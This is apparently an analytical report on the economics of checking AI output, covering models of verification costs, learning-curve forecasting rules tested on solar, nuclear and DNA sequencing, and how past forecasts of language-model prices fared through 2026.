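Producing the manuscripts was cheap compared with reading them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures is about $1,100 to $11,000. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, points out that other people bear the cost of checking the results.

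Mathematicians also want more from a proof than confirmation that it is correct. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on packing spheres in eight dimensions. The project's team received AI-written Lean code for the result, but found that cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again with AI help. Avigad and colleagues also warn that many of OpenAI's papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. In the Navier–Stokes case, Huxiu reports at least two such differences, including how many derivatives of the input the proof requires. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that the solution is correct, but a mathematician who wants to build on it still has to work out which version Lean checked.

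### Catalini's argument that human checking sets the limit

In the model by Catalini and colleagues, these human costs eventually hold back the whole economy. Every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. It can be milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler detects, or years for an investment. Experience lets a verifier judge sooner. More computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the cost to verify.

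Companies automate a task when automation costs less than human labour. They can afford to verify the output when verification costs less than their budget for it. These two conditions sort tasks into four groups.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

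Suppose AI can cheaply do 80% of tasks, people can afford to verify 50%, and 40% of tasks meet both conditions. Companies then use AI without proper checks on the rest of what it can cheaply do, which is another 40% of all tasks. As computing power grows, AI becomes able to do every task cheaply, but people can still afford to verify only 50%, so the unchecked share rises to 50%.

Automation can also make verification more expensive by reducing the supply of experienced people. In the model, the stock of experience settles at

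experience = (practice on the job + simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades

If AI takes over junior staff's work and halves total practice, experience eventually halves too. At the same wage, a $50 verification then costs $100. A company that budgets $75 for it would stop paying for it.

The formula for the cost to verify probably overstates the cost of long tasks, because it multiplies a wage by the entire wait for the outcome. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating verification as responsibility for the result, which lasts until the outcome is known. But an investor who waits five years to learn whether a decision was right does other work in the meantime. Being responsible for the decision does carry a risk, but the paper doesn't estimate the cost of that risk.

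Their definitions also make the theory hard to test. Once a program can do a check, such as running tests on code, they count it as execution rather than verification, so cheaper automated checks can never be evidence that verification has become cheap. They do accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify even for someone who doesn't understand how the AI found them.

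### The reply that models make checking cheaper too

Cunningham expects models to take over much of the checking, and suggests that they may compare better with people as referees than as authors. He also argues that cheap generation and cheap checking make each other more valuable. A cheap way to test ideas helps someone with a hundred ideas more than someone with two, and cheap tests make it more worthwhile to generate a hundred.

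Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in an extension of their model, where companies use whichever form of verification costs less:

cost to verify = the smaller of (wage × feedback time / experience) and (a constant / computing power)

In Catalini and colleagues' model, doubling computing power halves the cost of an AI check, so every task appears to become affordable to verify with enough computing power. But the model also includes a penalty for blind spots that the checker and writer share. This penalty makes AI systems drift faster from what people want when AI does the checking. Catalini and colleagues assume the penalty is large but do not estimate it from data.

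The experiments on shared mistakes partly support this argument, because models do miss some of the same errors and each added model helps less than the last. But the checkers also caught many errors that the writing model had made, especially when the two came from different model families. AI checking therefore reduces errors but doesn't show how many remain, so a company that treats a clean report as proof of correctness will be overconfident.

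The systems in use fit parts of both accounts. At Anthropic, code output per engineer tripled in a year. If the number of changes also tripled, there are now 300 for every 100 before. The number with substantive comments would have risen from 16 to 162, so AI greatly increased the amount of checking. The number without them would also have risen, from 84 to 138, although the system may have read many of those changes and found nothing wrong. People still have to approve every change.

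AAAI's committee nearly tripled in a year, which suggests that human checking can expand quickly. But Biswas and colleagues observe that such growth means recruiting people who may have less experience. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, less experienced checkers raise the cost of verification unless their wages are low enough to compensate.

### Who bears the cost of an error

Whether a check is affordable also depends on who pays when the output is wrong. Suppose a check costs a company 50 cents and prevents an average of $1 in losses, of which the company would bear 30 cents and its customers the rest. The company would lose 20 cents on each check, even though the check saves 50 cents overall. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to check too little for this reason, and recommend stricter liability and compulsory insurance.

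The company would change its decision if a law made it bear more than half the losses or if the price fell by more than 40%. If the 50 cents pays for tokens, and token prices fall to a fifth each year, that would take about four months. If it pays for 30 seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour, cheaper tokens won't help unless they reduce the time needed.

Liability can also create a market for checking. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports Catalini's prediction that the companies that profit will be those that can understand and insure the risks of AI output. A company that promises to pay for errors must cover those its checkers miss, so its price will include those losses as well as the cost of the checks.

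## How cost forecasts fared for other technologies

Forecasts that checking will become affordable usually extrapolate from a few years of falling token prices. Researchers have tested this kind of extrapolation on dozens of older technologies, from beer to transistors, by comparing the forecasts with later costs.

### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant factor each year:

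cost after t years = cost now / D^t

D is the decline factor, so the waiting times calculated earlier all follow this rule.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Under this rule, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimate that w is 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts their cost by 23% (*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, 2017).

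The two rules give the same forecast when cumulative production grows by a constant factor G each year, because then D = G^w. Cumulative production of solar panels grew about 37% a year, and 1.37^0.38 is about 1.13. Dividing the price by 1.13 each year lowers it by about 11% a year, which matches the price record.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts if production growth slows. Suppose the total number of tokens models have ever processed grows tenfold a year while the price falls 5-fold a year, which makes w about 0.7. If the total then only doubles each year, the price will fall just 1.6-fold a year under Wright's law. A check that costs 100 times too much would then take 9.5 years to become affordable, compared with 2.9 years under Moore's law.

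Other technologies show some evidence of such a slowdown. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared periods of accelerating and steady growth in deployment in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*. Annual cost reductions sped up between the two periods in only 6 of 19 cases, although the saving per doubling increased in 10 of 17.

Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, but Lafond and colleagues point out that lower prices can also increase production. This makes the law hard to apply to tokens, whose use has grown partly because they became cheaper.

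### How well the rules predicted costs

To test a forecasting rule, researchers choose a past year, fit the rule to earlier data and compare its forecast with the costs that followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules this way on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using 10 to 39 years of data on each technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law did almost as well because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

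Lafond and colleagues reached a similar result using a different statistical model and data on 51 technologies. When one rule's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar one.

The rules have also done better than experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The rules' central forecasts were closer overall, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But both the experts and the rules underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because of government policies and changes in the market.

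These tests provide little evidence about whether a new technology will get cheaper at all. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) removed 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because they showed no significant improvement. The economist William Nordhaus warns in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* that the rules work only for technologies that survive, so they can't predict the path of very young ones. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

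Language-model prices have clearly fallen, so language models belong with the improving technologies. It is more useful to ask how far a forecast based on a short record could miss.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost falls by the usual factor, plus or minus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shocks out. The variance of the forecast error is then

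variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

σ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

Suppose a price has fallen 5-fold a year for three years, with σ = 0.5. The expected fall over the next three years is 125-fold. The variance is 0.25 × (3 + 3) = 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22, and e^1.22 is about 3.4. The actual fall has about a two in three chance of being between 37-fold and 425-fold.

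The table shows this margin for other horizons. A margin of 3.4 means the actual price could be 3.4 times higher or lower than the forecast.

| Years ahead | Expected fall | Margin with σ = 0.5 and 3 years of data | Margin with σ = 0.71 and 3 years of data | Margin with σ = 0.5 and 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5-fold | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 125-fold | 3.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3,125-fold | 6.2 | 14 | 3.5 |

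Forecasts with margins this wide are still useful when prices fall this fast. With σ = 0.5 and three years of data, a check that now costs 100 times too much has a 57% chance of being affordable after three years and a 97% chance after five. With σ = 0.71, the chances are 55% and 91%.

A σ of 0.5 may be too low for language models. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology's cost fell, the more erratic the fall was. For a 5-fold annual decline, the curve they fitted to this relationship gives a σ of about 0.71. Their straight-line fit gives 1.24, which would widen the three-year margin to 21-fold. Both values are extrapolations because no technology's cost fell that fast in their data. Language-model prices have fallen erratically, as the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond shows.

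Two other corrections widen the margin. Unusually good years tend to follow good ones. If this tendency is as strong as Farmer and Lafond found, the three-year margin rises from 3.4-fold to about 4.4-fold. The basic formula also treats σ as known. If a forecaster estimates σ from only three yearly changes, the margin must be about 5-fold to cover two thirds of outcomes, even without the first correction.

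Collecting more prices from the same three years would improve the estimate of σ and reduce measurement error, but only a longer record would make the trend much more certain. In a random walk, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them.

Farmer and Lafond tested a version of the formula that allows for runs of good and bad years. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the number of years ahead, about as expected. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

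### Solar panels and batteries

Forecasters badly underestimated the steady decline in the cost of solar power. A solar panel cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, according to Farmer and Lafond. By 2013 it cost $0.82 per watt, about 1/2,330 as much.

Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. The average projection implied a fall of only 23%, so the projected cost for 2020 was almost four times the actual cost.

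These projections came from large models of the energy system and the economy, whose designers didn't intend the projections as forecasts. Many models set a floor on the cost of solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors. A forecast made in 2010 with Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the official projections they examined.

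Battery prices also fell faster than forecast. They dropped from $450 per kilowatt-hour of storage to about $175 by 2020, below even the most optimistic projections of around $250, according to pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries*.

More recent projections are better but still too high. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies with more than 150 scenarios for solar power, wind power and batteries. Most projections for 2050 were close to what buyers already paid. For large US solar plants, the projected investment cost for 2050 was 30% above the current cost.

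Solar prices did not fall smoothly, however. Nagy and colleagues noted that prices had recently risen because materials had become more expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. A decade later, a steep fall in solar prices followed a collapse in the price of polysilicon, the main raw material. None of the projections in the 2025 review anticipated that fall, according to pv magazine. The rise in chip rents during 2026 could likewise interrupt the fall in token prices without ending it.

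Panels are also only part of the cost of solar electricity. Farmer and Lafond point out that the other costs of a solar installation have fallen more slowly than panel prices. As panels get cheaper, those costs make up more of the total, and further cuts in panel prices save less. The same happens with a checking system when people have to review what it flags.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Instead, the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants rose two- to threefold over the following decades. For several decades, US forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, according to an analysis cited by Farmer and Lafond.

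Experience building nuclear plants didn't reliably make them cheaper. Construction costs rose as the United States, Japan and West Germany added capacity, but stayed flat or fell slightly in India and South Korea, according to Phenomenal World (2023).

One explanation is that nuclear plants are large, complicated and slow to build. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that going from a feasibility study to a working plant can take ten years, so testing a new idea can take just as long. Solar manufacturers can try a new design much sooner. The high cost of a plant also keeps out competitors who might find savings.

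A test of past forecasts supports the idea that a technology's design affects how fast it gets cheaper. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, and researchers use the ratings to choose a likely rate of cost reduction. In the test, the projected ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

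By these criteria, language models are much closer to solar panels than to nuclear plants. Developers release new models every few months, and a provider can sell the same model to every customer. Checking systems often need more customising because each firm has to adapt and test them on its own documents.

### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing is the closest match to language models in how fast its cost fell. Figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute show that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to about $7,700 in October 2011. That is a 5.5-fold decline per year, within the range that Epoch AI gives for language models. The cost then fell only 1.3-fold per year, to about $525 in May 2022.

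Extending the 2007–2011 trend by three years gives a forecast of about $46 per genome in late 2014. The real cost was around $5,000, more than 100 times as much. With four years of data and the σ of 0.83 that Farmer and Lafond estimated for sequencing, the formula gives a standard deviation of 6.7-fold. The real cost was therefore about two and a half standard deviations above the forecast, which should happen less than 1% of the time.

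The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the underlying trend stays the same. Much of the fast decline in sequencing costs came from a switch to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and laboratories could make that switch only once. *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) explains that a long exponential trend is a series of S-shaped curves. Each innovation improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and the overall trend continues only if a new innovation takes over in time.

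Language-model prices could also start falling more slowly if developers stop finding new ways to cut costs. The history of sequencing costs suggests that even four years of 5-fold annual declines are weak evidence of another 5-fold decline in the fifth year.

Cheap sequencing also made other parts of the work relatively more expensive. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis asked in an article's title whether the $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis. *The real cost of sequencing*, published in 2016, examined how computing could keep up with the amount of data.

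As sequencing became cheaper, analysis became at least part of the bottleneck. Computers, which have also become cheaper, can do some of that analysis, but a specialist may still have to decide what an unusual genetic variant means for a patient. If sequencing costs $500 and a specialist spends five hours on the result at $120 an hour, the total is $1,100. Making sequencing free would cut that total by only 45%, compared with 93% when sequencing cost $7,700, assuming the same specialist fee.

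### How far these cases apply to language models

Cost forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Forecasters were too optimistic about nuclear power, and the trend in sequencing costs stopped holding within three years. The projections that proved too pessimistic about solar power assumed much slower declines than the historical trend. Forecasts of cheap checking usually assume that the recent trend will continue, so the solar errors give little reason to expect checking to become affordable sooner than forecast.

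Language-model prices are also falling faster than the prices of the technologies in the backtests. Among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, DNA sequencing had the fastest decline in cost, at about 2.3-fold a year on average. Transistor costs fell about 1.6-fold a year and solar panel costs 1.1-fold. No backtest shows how long a 5- or 10-fold annual decline usually lasts.

Both rules are less reliable for technologies with a short history. Jamasb (2007) found that simple learning curves overstate the effect of experience, particularly for newer technologies, because they leave out the contribution of research. This matters for language models because most of the recent price decline seems to come from better algorithms. If research drives the savings, serving more tokens will not by itself make each token cheaper.

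*The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that reasonable learning-curve models of electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, can give very different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. The forecast depends on whether experience in one country or with one design lowers costs for others. For language models, a forecaster would have to decide whether one company's experience lowers its competitors' costs, which depends partly on how much the company publishes and how easily competitors can copy its work.

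Competition adds another source of error. Lafond and colleagues warn that prices are a biased measure of costs when companies change their margins, for example by selling cheaply to win customers. If a price war causes part of a 5-fold annual decline, a forecaster who treats the whole decline as technical progress will expect prices to fall too far. Suppose a provider's costs fall 3-fold a year for two years while it cuts its price from twice its costs to just its costs. The price falls 18-fold, or 4.2-fold a year. If costs keep falling at the same rate, the price can fall only 9-fold over the next two years unless the provider sells at a loss.

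Cost forecasts also work best when the product stays the same. Farmer and Lafond call electricity a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour can serve as a fixed unit, while televisions improved so much that their prices are hard to compare over time. A benchmark score is meant to give language models a fixed unit, but adequate checks may not have one, because checkers may have to improve as errors get subtler.

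## How forecasts of language-model prices have fared

People have been forecasting language-model prices since at least 2023, so some of the forecasts can now be checked. Their accuracy depends heavily on what the forecaster expected to get cheaper. Between 2024 and 2026, some abilities became more than 100 times cheaper to buy, while the price of OpenAI's best model rose.

### The same ability for less

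In November 2024 Appenzeller estimated that the price of a fixed level of ability was falling 10-fold a year. He expected prices to keep falling but said the rate might slow, because he was less sure that some of the causes, such as storing models in fewer bits, could continue.

This estimate was about right or too cautious for abilities that were new at the time. At 10-fold a year, the price of matching o3's 75% score on GPQA Diamond would have fallen by a factor of about 30 in 18 months. By Roodman and Bye's figures, it fell by a factor of about 725 in less than 18 months.

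The estimate that prices fall 10-fold a year was probably too high for older abilities. Appenzeller found that a model matching GPT-3's score on MMLU cost $0.06 per million tokens in November 2024. If that price had fallen 10-fold a year, it would have reached about $0.003 by March 2026. But the lowest input price in Du's data, which run to early 2026, is $0.01. If no provider charged less, the price fell at most 6-fold in 16 months, or less than 4-fold a year. Du's list is not complete, so a cheaper model may have existed.

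Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the same rate in February 2025, writing in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10-fold every 12 months. As evidence he cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. List prices fell much less between those models, from $30 to $5 per million input tokens (6-fold) and from $60 to $15 per million output tokens (4-fold). Altman may have meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, 200 and 100 times less than GPT-4.

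Altman also expected lower prices to lead to much more use, and they did. But he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step up in ability multiplies the resources needed, which suggests that the best models will stay expensive.

*70% drop in AI costs* (ergophobe, 2026) quotes a slower estimate from a February 2026 New York Times article by the economist Jason Furman. Furman puts the price of GPT-4-level performance at $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and $0.40 in early 2026, a fall of about 70%, or 3.4-fold, a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap takes almost four years to close, compared with two at Altman's rate. The $0.40 is probably too high, because Epoch AI had already found a model that matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond for $0.12 in December 2024.

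Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, bet on how much cheaper it would become to reach a fixed score on a bug-fixing benchmark between mid-2024 and mid-2025 (*By what factor will the cost for SotA SWE-agents drop*). The question's author estimated a fall of about 200-fold, from $2.18 per problem to $0.01, and chose the answer "<250x". Traders had given that answer 31% and a fall of 250-fold or more 37%, so together they put 68% on a very large drop. The result is unreliable, though, because only nine people traded, the two prices come from different versions of the benchmark, and the cheaper model came out after the deadline.

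Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) predicted that every existing AI capability would soon be very cheap if the trends held. In February 2026 Epoch AI illustrated this with a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. After two years the task would cost $500 if prices fall 10-fold a year, the fast end of Epoch AI's range, or $2,000 if they fall 5-fold a year, the slow end.

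It is too early to judge that forecast, but the code-review test by Yang and colleagues hints at how it might apply to checking. In that test, the cost of matching one large model halved in about five months, a rate of about a 5-fold drop per year, although this is a single comparison.

### Gartner's forecast for a fixed size of model

In March, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that running a model with one trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. This is a forecast of providers' costs, not of the prices they charge. A 10-fold fall over five years is only about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap would take ten years to close.

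Gartner's rate is much lower than Appenzeller's mainly because Gartner holds model size fixed. Buyers also save when a smaller model can do the same work. Appenzeller noted that a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, which is a 5.6-fold reduction in size each year. If cost is proportional to size, combining this with Gartner's 1.6-fold annual rate gives about 9-fold a year, close to Appenzeller's 10-fold. The two forecasts are compatible as long as models keep shrinking that fast.

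Gartner's forecast looks cautious even given its own assumptions. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Five more years at that rate would cut costs by 86% without any other improvement. Gartner also expects savings from better model designs, fuller use of chips, and chips specialised for inference. One reason for caution is that providers will still be using older chips in 2030, and the costs Gartner forecasts are considerably higher in the scenarios that include them.

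Gartner also forecast that providers would not pass on all their savings, that agents would need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, and that total spending on inference would rise. The evidence so far is mixed. Spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between January and November 2026, but growth in business spending had almost stopped by the autumn.

### What forecasters expected OpenAI to charge

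Forecasting platforms have asked several questions about OpenAI's list prices. In June 2023, Metaculus asked whether the input price of the GPT-4 API would fall by at least two thirds before 2024 (*Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API*, 2023). Forecasters gave this a 43% chance, and it happened in November, when GPT-4 Turbo came out.

Traders later expected the decline to continue and were wrong. In Manifold's market *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?*, they bet on the price of OpenAI's next large model, measured as a weighted average that counts the input price twice and the output price once. At one point before the release, traders put 50% on a price below $30 per million tokens, 40% on $30 to $100, and 6% on $100 to $300. OpenAI charged exactly $100 by this measure. A price one cent lower would have fallen in the range that traders gave 40%, but they had put half of the probability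 on prices less than a third of the actual one.

The table applies the same formula to other OpenAI flagships. GPT-5.5's price comes from Tunguz's *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's comes from Willison (2026).

| Date | Model | Weighted price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $16 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $8 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $100 |
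| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $13 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $19 |

Anyone who extrapolated the first three prices would have expected a flagship to cost well under $1 by now.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI inference costs fall by 100x over the next 18 months?* shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. It would resolve yes if, by March 2026, either OpenAI's fast model became 100 times cheaper than GPT-4o mini or its best model became 100 times cheaper than GPT-4o. Traders put the chance at 32% at one point and 16% near the end. With two months left, a trader pointed out that the cheapest model on OpenAI's price page cost $0.25 per million input tokens, which was more than GPT-4o mini had cost and 167 times the target for a fast model. Even in December 2026, GPT-6 Luna's input price is 67 times that target.

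Several traders had asked whether the question was about models of the same class or the same quality. One thought that a future small model could easily outperform GPT-4o at a quarter of GPT-4o mini's price, but that prices within a class would not fall 100-fold. If the question had been about the cost of a particular ability, such as matching o3's score on GPQA Diamond, a 100-fold fall in 18 months would have been likely.

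Manifold's still-open question *What will the inference cost of the best publicly available LM be* expresses cost as the number of documents a model can process for a dollar, a unit that suits checking. One trader calculated that ChatGPT's model could process 187 documents of about 2,000 words for a dollar in early 2023. At today's input prices, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, can read about 47 such documents for a dollar, a quarter as many. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model that is far more capable than the original ChatGPT, can read about 3,700, or 20 times as many.

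### Predictions that AI would get more expensive

In the summer of 2025, Ethan Ding argued in *Tokens are getting more expensive* that falling prices would not rescue companies that sell AI products. Birchtree's *The cost to run LLM-powered apps is getting out of hand* quotes his main argument. Ding accepted the 10-fold fall in prices but thought it applied only to obsolete models. He argued that customers want the best model, which "always costs about the same", and expect it to do more each year.

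Ding was right that tasks would use more tokens and that frontier prices would not collapse. Running Artificial Analysis's benchmarks cost $2,767 with o1 in early 2025 and $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, according to a chart that Willison reproduces, although the set of benchmarks changed. In the same chart, the benchmarks cost more to run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 ($7,260) than with GPT-6 Astra ($5,324), although Astra's tokens cost five times as much as Sonnet's.

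Small models also differ in cost per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember have the same base prices as GPT-6 Luna. But at a score of about 34 on Artificial Analysis's index of ability, Haiku costs about 25 cents per task and Ember about 12 cents.

Competitive models have also become cheaper, contrary to the claim that only obsolete ones do. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It scored 55 on the same index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53 and cost five times as much per token. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

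Customers have also become more willing to use less capable models. Willison quotes Drew Breunig, who recalls that developers used to see little point in economising because the next model would cost the same or less. Then the high cost of Anthropic's Fable made them consider which model to use for each task. By September 2026, frontier models made up a falling share of the tokens Ramp's customers bought.

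Ding also doubted that companies could keep selling unlimited use for a flat monthly fee. Flat-rate plans have survived so far. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave subscribers on their $100, $200 and $500 monthly plans an equal amount of credit to spend on metered use.

Bills have nevertheless risen for many heavy users. In July 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was "about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'" (Fortune, 2025), repeating Strauss's phrase about nuclear power. A year later, a blogger writing as Sancho Panza complained that "the meter is only going up". One engineer on the blogger's team had spent $500 in a day trying Fable. The blogger also wrote that when a new GPT model comes out, the old one keeps its price for a while and then disappears. That is mostly true, although a newer model can usually do the same work for less.

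OpenAI still meters usage. Roytburg reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would love to stop counting tokens and charge business customers only for completed work. The top 1% of Ramp's customers by AI spending were then paying about $7,200 per employee each month, though they had cut that figure by nearly 10% in August.

In the first half of 2026, many people expected scarce computing power to keep prices high. Morgan Stanley warned that up to $300 billion of bonds that finance data centres could be vulnerable if token prices did not keep up. Tunguz argued in May that vendors had been subsidising their models and were now raising prices because cash was tight. The table compares the prices he listed for flagship models with those in December, in dollars per million input and output tokens.

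| Company | Flagship in May | Similar model in December | Top model in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $2 / $12 | $4 / $20 | $4 / $20 |
| Anthropic | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | $8 / $40 |

Tunguz was right about each company's top models. But Anthropic and OpenAI now each charge less for a model comparable to their flagship from May, and the average price businesses pay per token has fallen sharply since the spring.

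The technology analyst Benedict Evans predicted that fall in prices. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, published in July 2026, he called the shortage temporary and expected models to become a low-margin commodity. He gave no figures, and compared making a detailed forecast to writing a five-year plan for the broadband market in 1998. Prices fell as he predicted, but they did so before the new data centres he was counting on had eased the shortage.

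### Predictions of automatic checking

A February 2025 essay, *AI Hallucinations?*, predicted that falling prices would bring automatic fact-checking "very soon". Its author expected tools like Deep Research, which search the web and write long reports, to offer it, perhaps at a premium price. A model would check whether the cited sources support each claim, look for sources where the report cites none, and judge whether the inferences are reasonable. People would then no longer need to check everything carefully themselves.

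Products of this kind have appeared, mostly for specialists. Anthropic charges a premium price for its code reviewer, which fits the prediction, and the AAAI conference has used AI to review papers. According to Willison, Google markets Gemini 4 Hydrogen, one of its cheaper models, partly for running tests and verifying code changes. The closest thing to the checklists Cunningham predicted is in mathematics, where some AI-written papers now come with machine-checkable proofs.

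People still have to check what AI tools write for them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported in May 2026 that users were still failing to notice errors in plausible citations and confident answers.

For a premium product such as a paid research report, the quality of the check was probably a bigger obstacle than its price. Reading ten sources of 5,000 tokens each and writing a 2,000-token verdict would have cost 28 cents at GPT-4o's mid-2024 prices, and less than one cent with GPT-4o mini. Someone who pays for a research report could have afforded either, but the weaker model would have missed more errors or raised more false alarms.

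Price mattered much more for free products. Checking a billion chatbot answers a day this way would have cost $280 million a day with GPT-4o. With GPT-6 Luna, it would cost about $6 million a day, which is still more than $2 billion a year. Price cuts could therefore save a provider a lot of money, but it would save far more by checking only the answers that make factual claims.

Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the meanings of its answers. Scientific American cited the extra energy this uses as a drawback. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, ten answers of 500 tokens cost a quarter of a cent, so the token cost is no longer much of an objection.

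In software, people seem to be the bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review offset the gains.

Friar's idea of charging only for completed work could change who pays for checking. A provider that earns nothing for failed work has a reason to check its work before delivering it, but the customer would still need a way to tell whether the work was complete.

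### Forecasts of AI progress in general

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

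Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

Todd's comparisons mainly cover abilities, use and revenue, so they offer little evidence that price forecasts are also too cautious. Faster progress would make a fixed check cheaper sooner, but it could also shorten the time that check stays adequate.

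The revenue forecasts also provide little evidence about prices, because revenue can grow while prices fall. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. If the same held for Altman's claim that prices fall 10-fold every 12 months, each 10-fold fall would take one to three years, and a 100-fold gap would take two to six years to close. But Todd derived the rule from forecasts of progress in general, and the price of abilities that models have newly reached has often fallen faster than Altman said.

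Todd's explanation for his own early errors also applies poorly to prices. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Appenzeller and Altman instead extrapolated the fast recent trend in full, which made them less likely to underestimate how fast prices would fall and more likely to overestimate it if the decline slowed.
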